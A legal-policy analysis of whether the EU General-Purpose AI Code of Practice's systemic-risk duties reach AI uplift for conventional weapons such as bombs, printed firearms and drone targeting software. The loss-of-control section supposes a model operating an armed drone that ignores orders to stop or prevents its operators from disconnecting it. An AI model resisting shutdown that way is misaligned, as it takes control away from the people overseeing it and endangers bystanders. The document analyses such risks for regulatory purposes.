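# Conventional weapons uplift and the duty to identify further systemic risks under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

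## EU rules on systemic risk from AI models, and what conventional weapons uplift means

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It places extra duties on companies whose models are among the most advanced, because those models may carry "systemic risk", a legal category for large-scale harm. The Act sets out these duties in only a few lines, so independent experts wrote a voluntary rulebook that explains them in detail, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025.

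The Code's Safety and Security chapter (below, "the Code") names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, loss of control over a model, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. The list does not mention explosives, firearms, armed drones or missiles by name. But signatories must also search for other systemic risks, and it is not obvious from the text whether that search must cover a model's help with conventional weapons.

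### Which models fall under the rules

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Because this is hard to check, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can produce language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, typically takes about that much computing. A model that only plays chess or only forecasts the weather does not qualify, however much computing its training took, and by the same reasoning neither would software that only picks out vehicles in aerial footage. The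 guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A much smaller class of models counts as having systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out two ways for a model to qualify. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for an ordinary general-purpose model. The second is a decision by the Commission that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The criteria the Commission mentions for this decision include the number of users, scalability and access to tools.

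A provider (the company that places the model on the EU market) has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 mark, or of learning that it will. It can then try to rebut the presumption, but it carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept existing mitigations as evidence that a model presents no systemic risk, so a provider could not rebut the presumption by showing that its model refuses questions about bombs. The refusals would count later, as part of the mitigation that the Act requires.

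The size of the class depends on which models count as "most advanced", and that changes over time. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a nonprofit's online copy of the Code. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and they urged the Commission to keep the class narrow, for instance by updating the threshold. The threshold in Article 51 was still 10^25 in July 2026.

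### What their providers must do

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the provision, lists four duties for the provider of a model with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour). It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, along with their sources. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies. It must also protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity.

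These duties still apply if the provider has its head office outside the EU or offers the model's parameters for free download, as long as the model reaches the EU market. They have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, dates the first formal requests to 24 August.

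### What makes a risk systemic

Article 55(1) does not list particular risks. How far the duty to assess them goes therefore depends on the definition of systemic risk, which the European Commission's *Article 3* gives in point 65 as one long clause. It has four parts:

1. There must be a risk. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so an unlikely catastrophe and a likely but smaller harm can both qualify.
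2. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The Act does not explain how strict "specific" is. The Code's chairs called this the core of the definition.
3. It must have a significant impact on the Union market. That impact can come from the models' reach. Alternatively, it can come from negative effects, actual or reasonably foreseeable, on any of five interests: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole.
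4. It must be something that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the model's provider, through the companies that build products on the model, to the people who use those products.

The definition probably refers to the Union market because the Act's legal basis lies largely in the EU's power to regulate its internal market, so even a threat to public security has to affect that market to qualify. The words "reasonably foreseeable" matter more in practice, because they allow a risk to count before any attack has happened. The grammar also leaves unclear whether the risk, its effects or its impact must be able to spread. For signatories, it is the impact, because Appendix 1.2.1 of the Code restates the definition as three "essential characteristics": the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market,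 and this impact can spread at scale.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives several examples of systemic risk, including lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons, difficulty controlling autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale. It doesn't mention conventional weapons, but because these are only examples, the omission is weak evidence that such weapons are excluded. The amending regulation in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, did not change the definition of systemic risk, Article 51 or Article 55.

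### The standing of the Code

No company has to sign the Code. Article 55(2) allows a provider to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, meaning a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to conform with the duties that the standard covers. Adherence to the Code creates no such presumption, as the European Commission points out. It is good but not conclusive evidence of compliance, so in principle the Commission could find that a company had kept to the Code and still failed to meet its duties under Article 55.

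Signing has advantages. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for showing compliance with the Act. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may treat their commitments as a reason to lower a fine. A company that doesn't sign must show how it complies with the Act by other adequate means. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the Code, and warns of more frequent requests for information and for access to models.

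The Code does not become law for non-signatories, though. The Commission once had the power to give a code general validity throughout the Union, but the 2026 amendment replaced the paragraph containing that power with one that omits it. Article 55 applies to non-signatories directly. If a model's help with conventional weapons is a systemic risk within Article 3(65), they must assess it just as signatories must, whether or not the Code lists it.

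The European Commission's official page for the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), listed 21 companies as signatories in September 2026. The best-known developers among them are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. In April 2026 the list had 28 names besides xAI, and eight small firms are no longer listed. Providers without a systemic-risk model may also sign the Safety and Security chapter, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies carry out these assessments.

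Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed the Code. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta had already announced its refusal when the first signatures came in. Meta objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either. Article 55 of the Act applies to any model with systemic risk that these three companies place on the EU market.

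Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, a risk can enter a signatory's assessment in two ways. The signatory must always include the four specified risks. It must also run a structured search for others, starting from broad types of risk that include risks to safety and to public security, and decide which of the candidates are systemic. For each risk included in either way, the signatory must develop scenarios, evaluate the model, estimate probability and severity, and set criteria for what is acceptable. It may put the model on the market only if the risk meets those criteria. The Code requires none of these steps for a risk that is not included in either way, so the search is especially important for weapons outside the CBRN category.

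### Uplift

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the ability a person gains from an AI model, compared with what they could do without it. The Code's glossary does not define the term, although Measure 3.2 gives "human uplift studies" as an example of how to evaluate a model.

Suppose that such a study asks 100 people without relevant training to attempt a harmless task that stands in for one step in making a weapon. They have a search engine, and 10 of them succeed. Another 100 people with similar backgrounds have the search engine and an AI model, and 25 succeed. The uplift is 25% − 10%, or 15 percentage points. As a ratio, success is two and a half times as likely with the model. Both figures are useful because a success rate that rises from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 has tripled, even though nearly everyone still fails.

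The measured uplift can depend heavily on what the new model is compared with. Suppose another 100 people use an older model that anyone can download, and 22 of them succeed. The new model still adds 15 percentage points over the search engine, but only 3 over the older model. The smaller number may well be the relevant one, because the legal category concerns the most advanced models.

The same uplift can also pose different risks depending on how many people attempt the task. If 20 people a year attempted the real task and the 15-point figure carried over to them, the model would add three successes a year (20 × 0.15). With 1,000 attempts it would add 150. The harm also depends on what each success can do, and on the steps that the study left out, such as obtaining materials or avoiding the police. A success rate among novices also leaves out skilled people who would have succeeded anyway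 but may work faster or on a larger scale with a model.

### Conventional and autonomous weapons

Conventional weapons are those that are not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN), such as firearms, explosives, armed drones and missiles. The Code does not define the term. Weapons are classified by what causes the harm, so a drone that drops a grenade is conventional, but it becomes a chemical weapon if it sprays a nerve agent. A single conventional weapon, such as a truck bomb, can kill more than a hundred people. Some authorities and companies add explosives to the CBRN group and call it CBRNE, which takes bombs out of the conventional category. Many conventional weapons and explosives also have ordinary lawful users, including hunters, quarry operators and demolition engineers, so asking about them is weaker evidence of harmful intent than asking about nerve agents.

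Conventional weapons uplift is the help a model gives someone who wants to make, obtain or use a conventional weapon. The model may explain a design, find a fault in it, write software or plan an attack. A person carries out the remaining steps, and the model is not part of the weapon itself.

Discussions of AI and arms often confuse conventional weapons uplift with the use of AI inside a weapon. Software on board a drone may hold it steady, keep it on course when someone jams the radio link, or recognise a target. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A drone that only steers itself while an operator chooses what to hit does not meet that definition. The software on board need not be a general-purpose model, and a narrow program for recognising targets would fall outside the rules on such models for the same reason as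 the chess program. But if a chatbot gave someone code that lets a drone choose its own targets, that would be uplift towards an autonomous weapon, even with no language model on board.

Lawful military use is a separate matter from the malicious use by novices that uplift studies examine. An army may use a general-purpose model for logistics, intelligence analysis or planning strikes, under state authority and subject to the laws of war, though people may have good reasons to object. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems from the Act in so far as they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because that exclusion covers systems and Article 55 covers models, the most natural reading is that a company selling its model to the general public keeps its systemic-risk duties when a defence ministry also becomes a customer.

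## What the named risks of CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control already cover

A risk from conventional weapons can fall under one of the four named risks even though the list doesn't mention these weapons. For example, a signatory's work on cyber offence may already cover the hacking of a fleet of armed drones. The broader the four definitions are, the less is left for the open-ended search for other systemic risks.

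Appendix 1.4 treats the four risks as systemic from the start, so a signatory cannot leave one out by arguing that it isn't systemic. Under Measure 4.1, the signatory must also define tiers (measurable levels of model capability) for each of the four, including at least one tier beyond what the model can do. For a risk that the signatory finds through its own search, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

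Eight cases can test what the named risks cover. In four, a model helps someone make a homemade explosive, a 3D-printed firearm, a guided munition, or software that lets small drones navigate and choose targets without a pilot. In two more, a drone disperses a chemical agent, or attackers use conventional weapons against a nuclear or chemical site. In the last two, a hacker seizes a fleet of drones, or a model operating a weapon escapes human direction.

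The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code doesn't define "weapon", "CBRN", "large-scale" or "sophisticated". It defines "including" as introducing a minimum set of items, to which others can be added. The definitions of CBRN, cyber offence and harmful manipulation each have a sentence that begins "This includes", so their examples are not complete lists. But any added example must still fall under the risk being defined. Help with hiding a nerve agent from the police could reasonably be added to the CBRN examples because it makes a chemical attack easier, but help with a rifle could not, because a rifle is not a CBRN weapon.

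Under the Code, when the meaning of Appendix 1 is in doubt, Signatories should interpret it in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. This rule can settle borderline cases, but only where there is real doubt about the wording. A truck bomb, for example, is clearly not a chemical weapon, even if it kills more people than a small chemical attack.

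### Why explosives are not "chemical"

The Code describes the first named risk as "risks from enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents". It sets no minimum size for an attack or accident. A reader might expect "chemical" to cover explosives, since explosives are chemicals and most bombs work by a very fast chemical reaction.

Arms control law does not treat conventional explosives as chemical weapons, because it classifies chemical weapons by how they cause harm. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees, defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals "through its chemical action on life processes". Chlorine meets this definition because it can destroy a person's lungs. A munition counts as a chemical weapon only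 if it is specifically designed to cause harm through the toxic properties of what it releases. A conventional bomb is also set off by a chemical reaction, but it harms people through blast, heat and fragments.

Some explosives are also poisonous to handle, but the Convention permits military purposes that do not depend on toxicity. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* describes a chemical weapon as a chemical used to cause intentional death or harm "through its toxic properties". This makes it hard to argue, on a very literal reading of the Convention, that a poisonous explosive becomes a chemical weapon in a terrorist's hands because the terrorist's purpose is not a military one.

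The Code does not refer to the Convention, so the treaty is only evidence of what specialists mean by "chemical". The abbreviation CBRNE, which the United States has used in the names of National Guard units since the 2000s, is further evidence. The E, for explosives, would be pointless if "chemical" already included bombs. The Code's drafters used CBRN. They may simply have copied the four adjectives from the AI Act without thinking about explosives, but such an oversight would not bring explosives into the definition.

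The best textual argument for counting conventional explosives as a chemical risk is that the Code refers to chemical "attacks or accidents" and not only to chemical weapons. Many people would call an explosion at a fertiliser store a chemical accident, so perhaps a signatory should consider whether its model gives dangerous advice on storing reactive substances. But treating every bombing as a chemical attack would be a much broader reading, and hardly anyone uses the phrase that way.

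So help with a homemade bomb is outside the CBRN risk unless the bomb is a "dirty bomb", which uses an ordinary explosive to scatter radioactive material. Help with the explosive part then counts as help with designing a radiological weapon, though the advice might be identical to that for an ordinary bomb. A thorough CBRN assessment could therefore test some knowledge of explosives without measuring whether the model makes ordinary bombings easier.

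None of the four definitions covers 3D-printed firearms. They harm people with projectiles, and printing one does not involve attacking a computer or losing control of a model.

### Means of delivery and attacks on hazardous sites

A model might help a chemical attacker only with delivering the agent to the victims. The Code covers such help, because its CBRN definition extends to the "release, distribution, and use of related weapons or materials". "Distribution" could mean spreading an agent through the air or passing it on to other people, but under either reading, "release" and "use" already cover an attack in which a drone sprays a nerve agent over a crowd.

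The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers delivery, and the OPCW gives missiles, bombs and spray tanks as examples. The Code's wording is wider than the treaty's in one respect. The treaty covers devices "specifically designed" for chemical attack, which would not describe an ordinary crop-spraying drone, although the OPCW's explanation does extend to civilian items that someone intends to use in this way. Under the Code, the drone's origin is irrelevant because the test is whether the model significantly lowers the barriers to an attack or significantly increases its potential impact. The impact criterion also covers a skilled attacker who already has the agent and only wants to spread it more effectively.

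There is some doubt about milder chemicals. The Convention's definition of a toxic chemical includes those that only incapacitate people temporarily. Police may use tear gas, but it counts as a chemical weapon when an army uses it as a method of warfare. A signatory could reasonably ask whether dropping tear gas on a football crowd from a drone would be a chemical attack in the Code's sense. The rule for doubtful cases applies here, and the low severity of most such incidents would count against including them.

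The same guided missile can often carry a conventional, chemical or nuclear warhead. It is more sensible to read "related weapons" as weapons related to a CBRN attack than as anything that could carry a CBRN payload, since the broader definition would cover most missiles, many drones and arguably trucks. Under the narrower reading, help with a missile would count if the missile were meant for a chemical warhead but not if it were meant for a high-explosive one.

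A request for help will not always reveal the payload, and a signatory has to assess its model across all its users. Suppose a model's advice on guidance made possible a hundred conventional attacks and one chemical attack. Only the chemical attack would count towards the CBRN risk. The signatory could correctly conclude that its model adds little to that risk, and the hundred other attacks would appear nowhere in the analysis. The words on delivery therefore cover less of conventional weapons uplift than they might seem to.

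An attack on a nuclear or chemical site with ordinary explosives is harder to classify, because the weapon is conventional but the attack may release chlorine from a tank or radioactive material from a store. The Code refers to the release of "materials" as well as weapons, so its definition fits an attack meant to cause such a release. The Convention gives some support to this reading. It classes toxic chemicals by their intended purpose, and poisoning the neighbourhood is not a permitted purpose, so the chlorine may well be a chemical weapon even though the bomb, which was not designed to spread poison, is not. An unintended leak could still be a chemical or nuclear accident. If the attackers only destroy the offices and nothing leaks, no CBRN attack or accident has taken place.

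The model's contribution also matters. Advice on how to cause a leak at a chemical plant helps cause a release, whereas general advice on explosives that an attacker later happens to use at such a plant is hardly different from help with any other bomb. A signatory would have to judge how often such general advice might lead to a release. Because a release could do great harm, the Code's rule for doubtful cases gives the signatory some reason to include even an unlikely one.

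### "Weapons development" in recital 110

Someone who finds this reading too narrow can turn to recital 110 of the AI Act. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before a law's articles. They explain the law and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties of their own. Recital 110 is relevant here because Appendix 1.4's drafters stated that they had taken it into account.

*Recital 110* of the EU AI Act lists risks that "international approaches have so far identified", separated by semicolons. One item is CBRN risks, "such as" the lowering of barriers to entry, "including for weapons development". On the wider reading, that last phrase covers weapons of every kind. The word "including" does make it look like an addition, and nothing directly before "weapons" limits it to CBRN.

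Selective quotation makes the wider reading look stronger. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) ask whether the Act's systemic-risk duties apply to a model that designs proteins. They first present the passage as part of the recital's treatment of CBRN risks, but later quote only the words on lower barriers to entry for weapons development. The shorter quotation isn't misleading in their paper, which is about biological weapons throughout, but a reader who saw it alone could easily think that the recital covered rifles and missiles.

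The punctuation counts against that reading. The words on weapons are in the same semicolon-separated item as the CBRN risks, and they follow "such as", so they give an example of a CBRN risk. The next item, on offensive cyber capabilities, also names the risk and then gives examples after "such as".

The history of the passage also supports the narrower reading. In July 2023 several AI companies agreed to the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). These included attention to "bio, chemical, and radiological risks", with lower barriers to "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use" as the example. On 30 October 2023 (CAIDP, *Hiroshima AI Process*), the G7 leaders agreed a similar text, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It added nuclear risks to the item and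 inserted "including for non-state actors" before the words on weapons.

Recital 110 is missing the same comma as the G7 text, so its drafters probably worked from that text. They cut the reference to non-state actors but kept the word "including", which had introduced a group of people in the G7 version. The weapons in that version were clearly CBRN weapons, because the item was a separate bullet point under the CBRN heading. The recital's apparent breadth is therefore most likely an editing accident.

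The recital also covers "the effects of interaction and tool use", with the capacity to control physical systems and to interfere with critical infrastructure as examples. This item seems to fit drones better, since a model that flies an armed drone controls a physical system. But it has always been separate from the item on weapons. The White House document gives it its own bullet point, and the G7 text puts it under risks to health and safety. Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists control of physical systems as a risk source, meaning something that may give rise to a systemic risk, and not as a named risk. The same appendix mentions "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities" beside CBRN, also as a source, so the phrase is relevant to the open-ended search for further systemic risks but does not enlarge the named CBRN risk.

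Other words in the recital are broad enough to cover conventional weapons. It mentions major accidents, public safety and public security, and the first item in its list is "potential intentional misuse", with no limit on the means. The words "so far" suggest that the list may grow. This supports the argument that conventional weapons uplift can be a systemic risk, but it doesn't add a fifth risk to Appendix 1.4 or change what "chemical" means there.

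### Hacking a weapon and programming one

The definition of cyber offence has a threshold that the CBRN definition lacks. It covers "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems", which most naturally means that an attack must be both large-scale and sophisticated. A million crude phishing emails would not qualify, nor would a sophisticated break-in to one hobbyist's drone. The reference to critical systems means signatories should consider attacks on targets such as power grids, but it does not clearly exempt those attacks from the threshold.

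The Code gives no figure for either word. Elsewhere, the glossary describes the outside attackers against whom signatories must at least protect their own models as equivalent to about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. This is the closest the Code comes to a benchmark, but it serves a different purpose and only hints at what the drafters considered a serious operation.

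A second sentence in the definition refers to lower barriers in "offensive cyber operations" without mentioning their size. The sentence explains what enabling large-scale attacks includes, so help with small attacks probably counts only in so far as it leads to large ones, although someone could argue that it covers all hacking. A small attack can quickly become a large one, because drones of the same make usually run the same software and a method that works on one may work on thousands. This seems to be why the Code lists "attack scaling" among its examples.

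Seizing a drone fleet can therefore meet the definition, but does not always. Suppose a model finds a flaw in the server through which a delivery company controls several hundred drones, and writes a program to exploit it. The Code mentions both finding flaws and writing exploits, and a single intrusion gives the attacker the whole fleet. Seizing five drones whose owner never changed the default password would be a much weaker case. Between these two examples, the rule for doubtful cases would make it relevant whether the drones carried weapons and whether they were flying over a city.

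Once such an attack counts as cyber offence, the signatory has to estimate the severity of the harm under Measure 3.4. Deaths from the captured drones belong in that estimate because they are consequences of the intrusion. To this extent, work on cyber offence covers a risk from conventional weapons.

Writing a weapon's own software falls outside the usual meaning of "cyber-attack". The Code does not define the term, but people normally use it for interference with a computer system without the permission of those responsible for it. Someone who buys small drones and programs them to find and attack people has not interfered with anyone else's computer system, and neither has someone who writes the software that steers a guided munition. If hackers stole the plans for a munition from its manufacturer, the theft might count as a cyber-attack, but building the munition would not.

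High scores in cyber tests are some evidence that a model can also program drones, because they reflect general skill with code. But breaking into a simulated network does not show whether a model can keep a real aircraft stable in wind or recognise a person from the air. Safeguards against cyber offence may not carry over to drones either. A filter for malicious code could easily let a navigation program through, because most people who write such programs have lawful reasons.

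### Autonomous weapons and loss of control

The Code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An autonomous weapon does not meet this definition merely by acting without human direction for a time, because humans can still be able to direct, modify or shut down any model it uses.

Suppose that someone asks a model for targeting software, installs it on ten drones and launches them to attack whatever matches a description. Perhaps nobody can call the drones back, just as nobody can call back a bullet, but they are doing what their owner wanted. Nobody has lost control of the model that wrote the software either, because it is still on its provider's servers, where the provider can change it or switch it off.

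The result would probably be the same if the drones malfunctioned and attacked their owner. The Code's definition of loss of control refers to "a model", which the glossary uses to mean a general-purpose model with systemic risk, while "AI model" can mean any model. A small program that recognises targets on board a drone is not a model in the first sense, so its failure would be a loss of control over a weapon, not over a model.

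The definition also mentions "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" as a way loss of control may arise. This would matter if a model began to build drone software on its own initiative, but it is less relevant when a person asks for the software and decides how to use it.

A frontier model might itself operate a weapon, for example by receiving video from an armed drone, choosing the targets and sending the commands. If it then ignored an order to stop or prevented its operators from disconnecting it, this would fit the definition of loss of control exactly, and the weapon would make the possible harm worse. The provider could not exclude this scenario merely because someone else connected the model to the drone. According to the Code, signatories should take account of other software into which people may integrate their model, as far as this is reasonably foreseeable,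 and access to physical systems is one of the listed risk sources. How foreseeable integration into a weapon is will depend partly on the provider's customers and on what its terms allow.

If a terrorist has a model pilot the same armed drone and the model follows every instruction, this is misuse rather than loss of control, because humans are still reliably directing the model. Nor does the case fall under CBRN if the payload is conventional, or under cyber offence if the terrorist owns the drone. Having a frontier model in the weapon, however autonomous, is therefore not enough to bring a case under the named risks.

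Mistakes are harder to classify. A model that operates a weapon might mistake an ambulance for a tank, and its operators could say they were unable to "reliably direct" it. But if that were enough, almost any serious error by a model would count as loss of control, and the Code lists poor reliability separately, as one possible source of systemic risk. "Accident" seems the better word when the operators can stop the model after its first mistake. The distinction is much less clear if hundreds of drones act faster than anyone can intervene, and the severity of the harm would be a reason to treat that case as loss of control.

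Harmful manipulation, the last named risk, could cover a model that deceives a senior commander into ordering an attack, but it does not cover help with making, obtaining or using conventional weapons.

### The eight cases compared

The table assumes a conventional payload unless it mentions another.

| Case | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Homemade explosive | Not caught | It harms by blast and fragments; the answer changes if it scatters a CBRN material |
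| 3D-printed firearm | Not caught | No definition fits |
| Software for drones that navigate and choose targets | Not caught | Nobody attacks a computer system, and the model that wrote the software stays under control |
| Design of a guided munition | Not caught | The answer changes if the design is for a CBRN warhead |
| Drone that disperses a chemical agent | Caught (CBRN) | The definition covers release and use |
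| Conventional attack on a nuclear or chemical site | Partly caught (CBRN) | It depends on whether the attack could release dangerous material, and on what the model contributed |
| Seizure of a drone fleet by hacking | Partly caught (cyber offence) | The attack has to be large-scale and sophisticated |
| Model that operates a weapon and escapes direction | Caught (loss of control) | Humans can no longer direct or shut down the model |

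The named risks do not cover four cases: homemade explosives, 3D-printed firearms, drone software and guided munitions. These are the most typical examples of conventional weapons uplift, in which a person gets help with a weapon and then uses it as intended. Two other cases are only partly covered. The named risks leave out attacks on hazardous sites that could not release anything, and hijackings that are too small or too simple to count as cyber offence. They also leave out a model that pilots an armed drone on a terrorist's instructions.

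These cases enter the assessment only if the signatory identifies them through its own search. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, find it uncertain whether providers and the AI Office will in practice consider other risks that the list omits, such as discrimination and environmental damage, since the Code clearly focuses on the four named risks. The same doubt applies to bombs and guns, because they also depend on the signatory's search.

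## The duty to identify risks beyond the named four, and how its wording changed

Measure 2.1, point (1), governs the search for risks beyond the named four. Under the final text, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the signatory compiles a list of candidate risks, analyses their characteristics, and identifies the ones that are systemic. The words "Signatories will identify" introduce both this search and the four named risks, so the search is mandatory. But the Code fixes the outcome only for the named risks, so a signatory can search properly and find no other systemic risks.

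### Compiling the list

A risk belongs on the list if it "could stem from the model and be systemic". This threshold is low because the signatory does not have to believe the harm is likely or to have shown that its model has the relevant capability.

Risk identification starts from the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which range from public health to society as a whole and match the five interests in the Act's definition of systemic risk. Under the Code, these types can overlap. For example, a bombing, or almost any other serious attack with a conventional weapon, threatens both safety and public security.

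The appendix adds examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile the list, ranging from major accidents and critical infrastructure to privacy, non-human welfare and concentration of power. Weapons are not among them. The nearest entry is probably "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content", which could cover written instructions for a bomb but would be an odd description of flight software. A compliance team that used only the examples might never list a weapons risk. That would be a mistake, because the list must be based on the five types, which the examples only illustrate.

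The signatory must also take three kinds of information into account. The first is information that is not specific to any model, such as research literature, incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts. The second is information about the signatory's own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. The third is any relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, or other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose.

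The AI Office can therefore raise conventional weapons with every signatory without amending the Code. If it published relevant information about armed drones, each signatory would have to consider that information when it next compiled its list. The signatory would still make the first decision about whether the risk is systemic.

Signatories should also extrapolate current trends in adoption and development when they identify systemic risks, under a recital of the Code that invokes the precautionary principle. If a provider's models are quickly getting better at programming, the provider should not leave drones off the list just because its latest model still writes poor flight software.

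### From candidate to systemic risk

In the second step, the signatory analyses the nature and sources of each candidate risk. Appendix 1.2 separates three essential characteristics of systemic risks from six contributing ones. The contributing characteristics are that the risk grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, can cause harm faster than anyone can counter it, can set off other harms, is hard to reverse, and can let a few people or events cause disproportionate damage. The Code does not specify how many of the six a risk should have. Presumably a risk could have all six and still fail because it lacks an essential one.

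Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies in how a model behaves) and 13 affordances and other circumstances, such as access to tools or the number of users. Under the Code, this list is not exhaustive, so a signatory cannot dismiss a source merely because the appendix omits it.

The third step is to use this analysis to identify which risks are systemic. It is no longer enough that a risk could be systemic, but it is unclear how much higher the threshold is. If a signatory thinks a risk has a one-in-five chance of meeting all three essential characteristics, that is surely enough for the list, but the Code does not settle whether it is enough for identification. The precautionary principle favours identifying such a risk if it could kill many people. But the Code also has a principle of proportionality, and fully analysing every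 one-in-five possibility would take effort away from likelier risks.

Most of the expensive work comes after the third step, so a signatory has some incentive to list many possible risks, which costs little, but to identify few of them as systemic.

### The search applied to drone software

Suppose a provider is about to release a model that programs very well. Someone might use it to write software that lets small armed drones navigate and choose targets without a pilot. This clearly belongs on the provider's list of candidate risks because it is a risk to public security, and also to safety if the drones might malfunction over a crowd. Records of past drone attacks would count as information that does not depend on the model, and the model's results on ordinary programming tests would count as information about the model.

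Several of the contributing characteristics fit. A more capable model presumably writes better flight software, more people might misuse a model that has more users, and a handful of attackers with a few dozen drones could do damage out of proportion to their number. Working code is also hard to recall once people have shared it. I am less sure that the harm would outpace countermeasures. Anyone can copy software in seconds, but an attacker still has to buy, arm and test drones, which gives the police or the provider some time to react.

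The obvious entry among the sources of systemic risk is "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities", which follows CBRN capabilities in the list of model capabilities. "Such" has two plausible readings, and whether the entry covers a drone with a conventional payload depends on which one is right. But the candidate risk does not depend on this entry alone, because several others are also relevant.

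One of them, "capabilities to control physical systems", fits a model that flies the drone itself. It fits a model that only writes the software less well, because that model controls nothing once the code is running on board. Tool use may matter more, and the Code's examples of it include interacting with hardware or software outside the model. A model that can test its code in a flight simulator and correct the faults that cause crashes gives an attacker much more help than one that can only write a first attempt.

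The entry on the "offence-defence balance" includes the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse the model. The signatory would have to estimate how many people want such software and could get the drones to run it, and how well airports, stadiums and power stations can defend themselves. Police and military specialists could help with these estimates, but an AI company may employ few of them. Appendix 1.3 also mentions how easily users can remove a model's safeguards and how the provider releases the model. Both would count heavily against a model whose parameters anyone can download.

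Finally, the signatory has to decide whether the risk has the three essential characteristics, and for drone software the answer is debatable. Even if it decides that the risk is not systemic, it must repeat the process before it places another model on the market. For its most capable models, it must normally also give the AI Office an updated report, based on a full assessment, at least every six months. It can reuse earlier analysis only where that analysis is still appropriate.

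### What a signatory owes for each risk it identifies

If the signatory identifies drone software as a systemic risk, it must do much the same work as for a named risk. Under Measure 2.2, it develops an appropriate number of scenarios in appropriate detail. One might involve a single attacker with ten drones at a public event, and another an organised group that attacks electricity substations. The choice of scenarios affects the testing, because Appendix 3 requires evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out the model's capabilities as the attackers in the relevant scenario.

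Measure 3.2 then requires state-of-the-art evaluations. The evaluation team needs technical skill and knowledge of the field, and the Code gives three years of directly relevant work as one indication of this. The team also needs adequate time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days in most cases. The signatory must normally bring in independent evaluators too, but may go ahead without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. This exception could matter for drones and explosives, since probably few people know both the weapons and language models.

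Once the signatory has estimated the probability and severity of harm, it applies its acceptance criteria. For drone software, a model might reach a tier if it enables a novice to produce a program that works in a realistic simulator. For risks outside the named four, Measure 4.1 lets a signatory that finds tiers unsuitable use other criteria. It might accept the risk only as long as the model adds little to what people can already do with free software.

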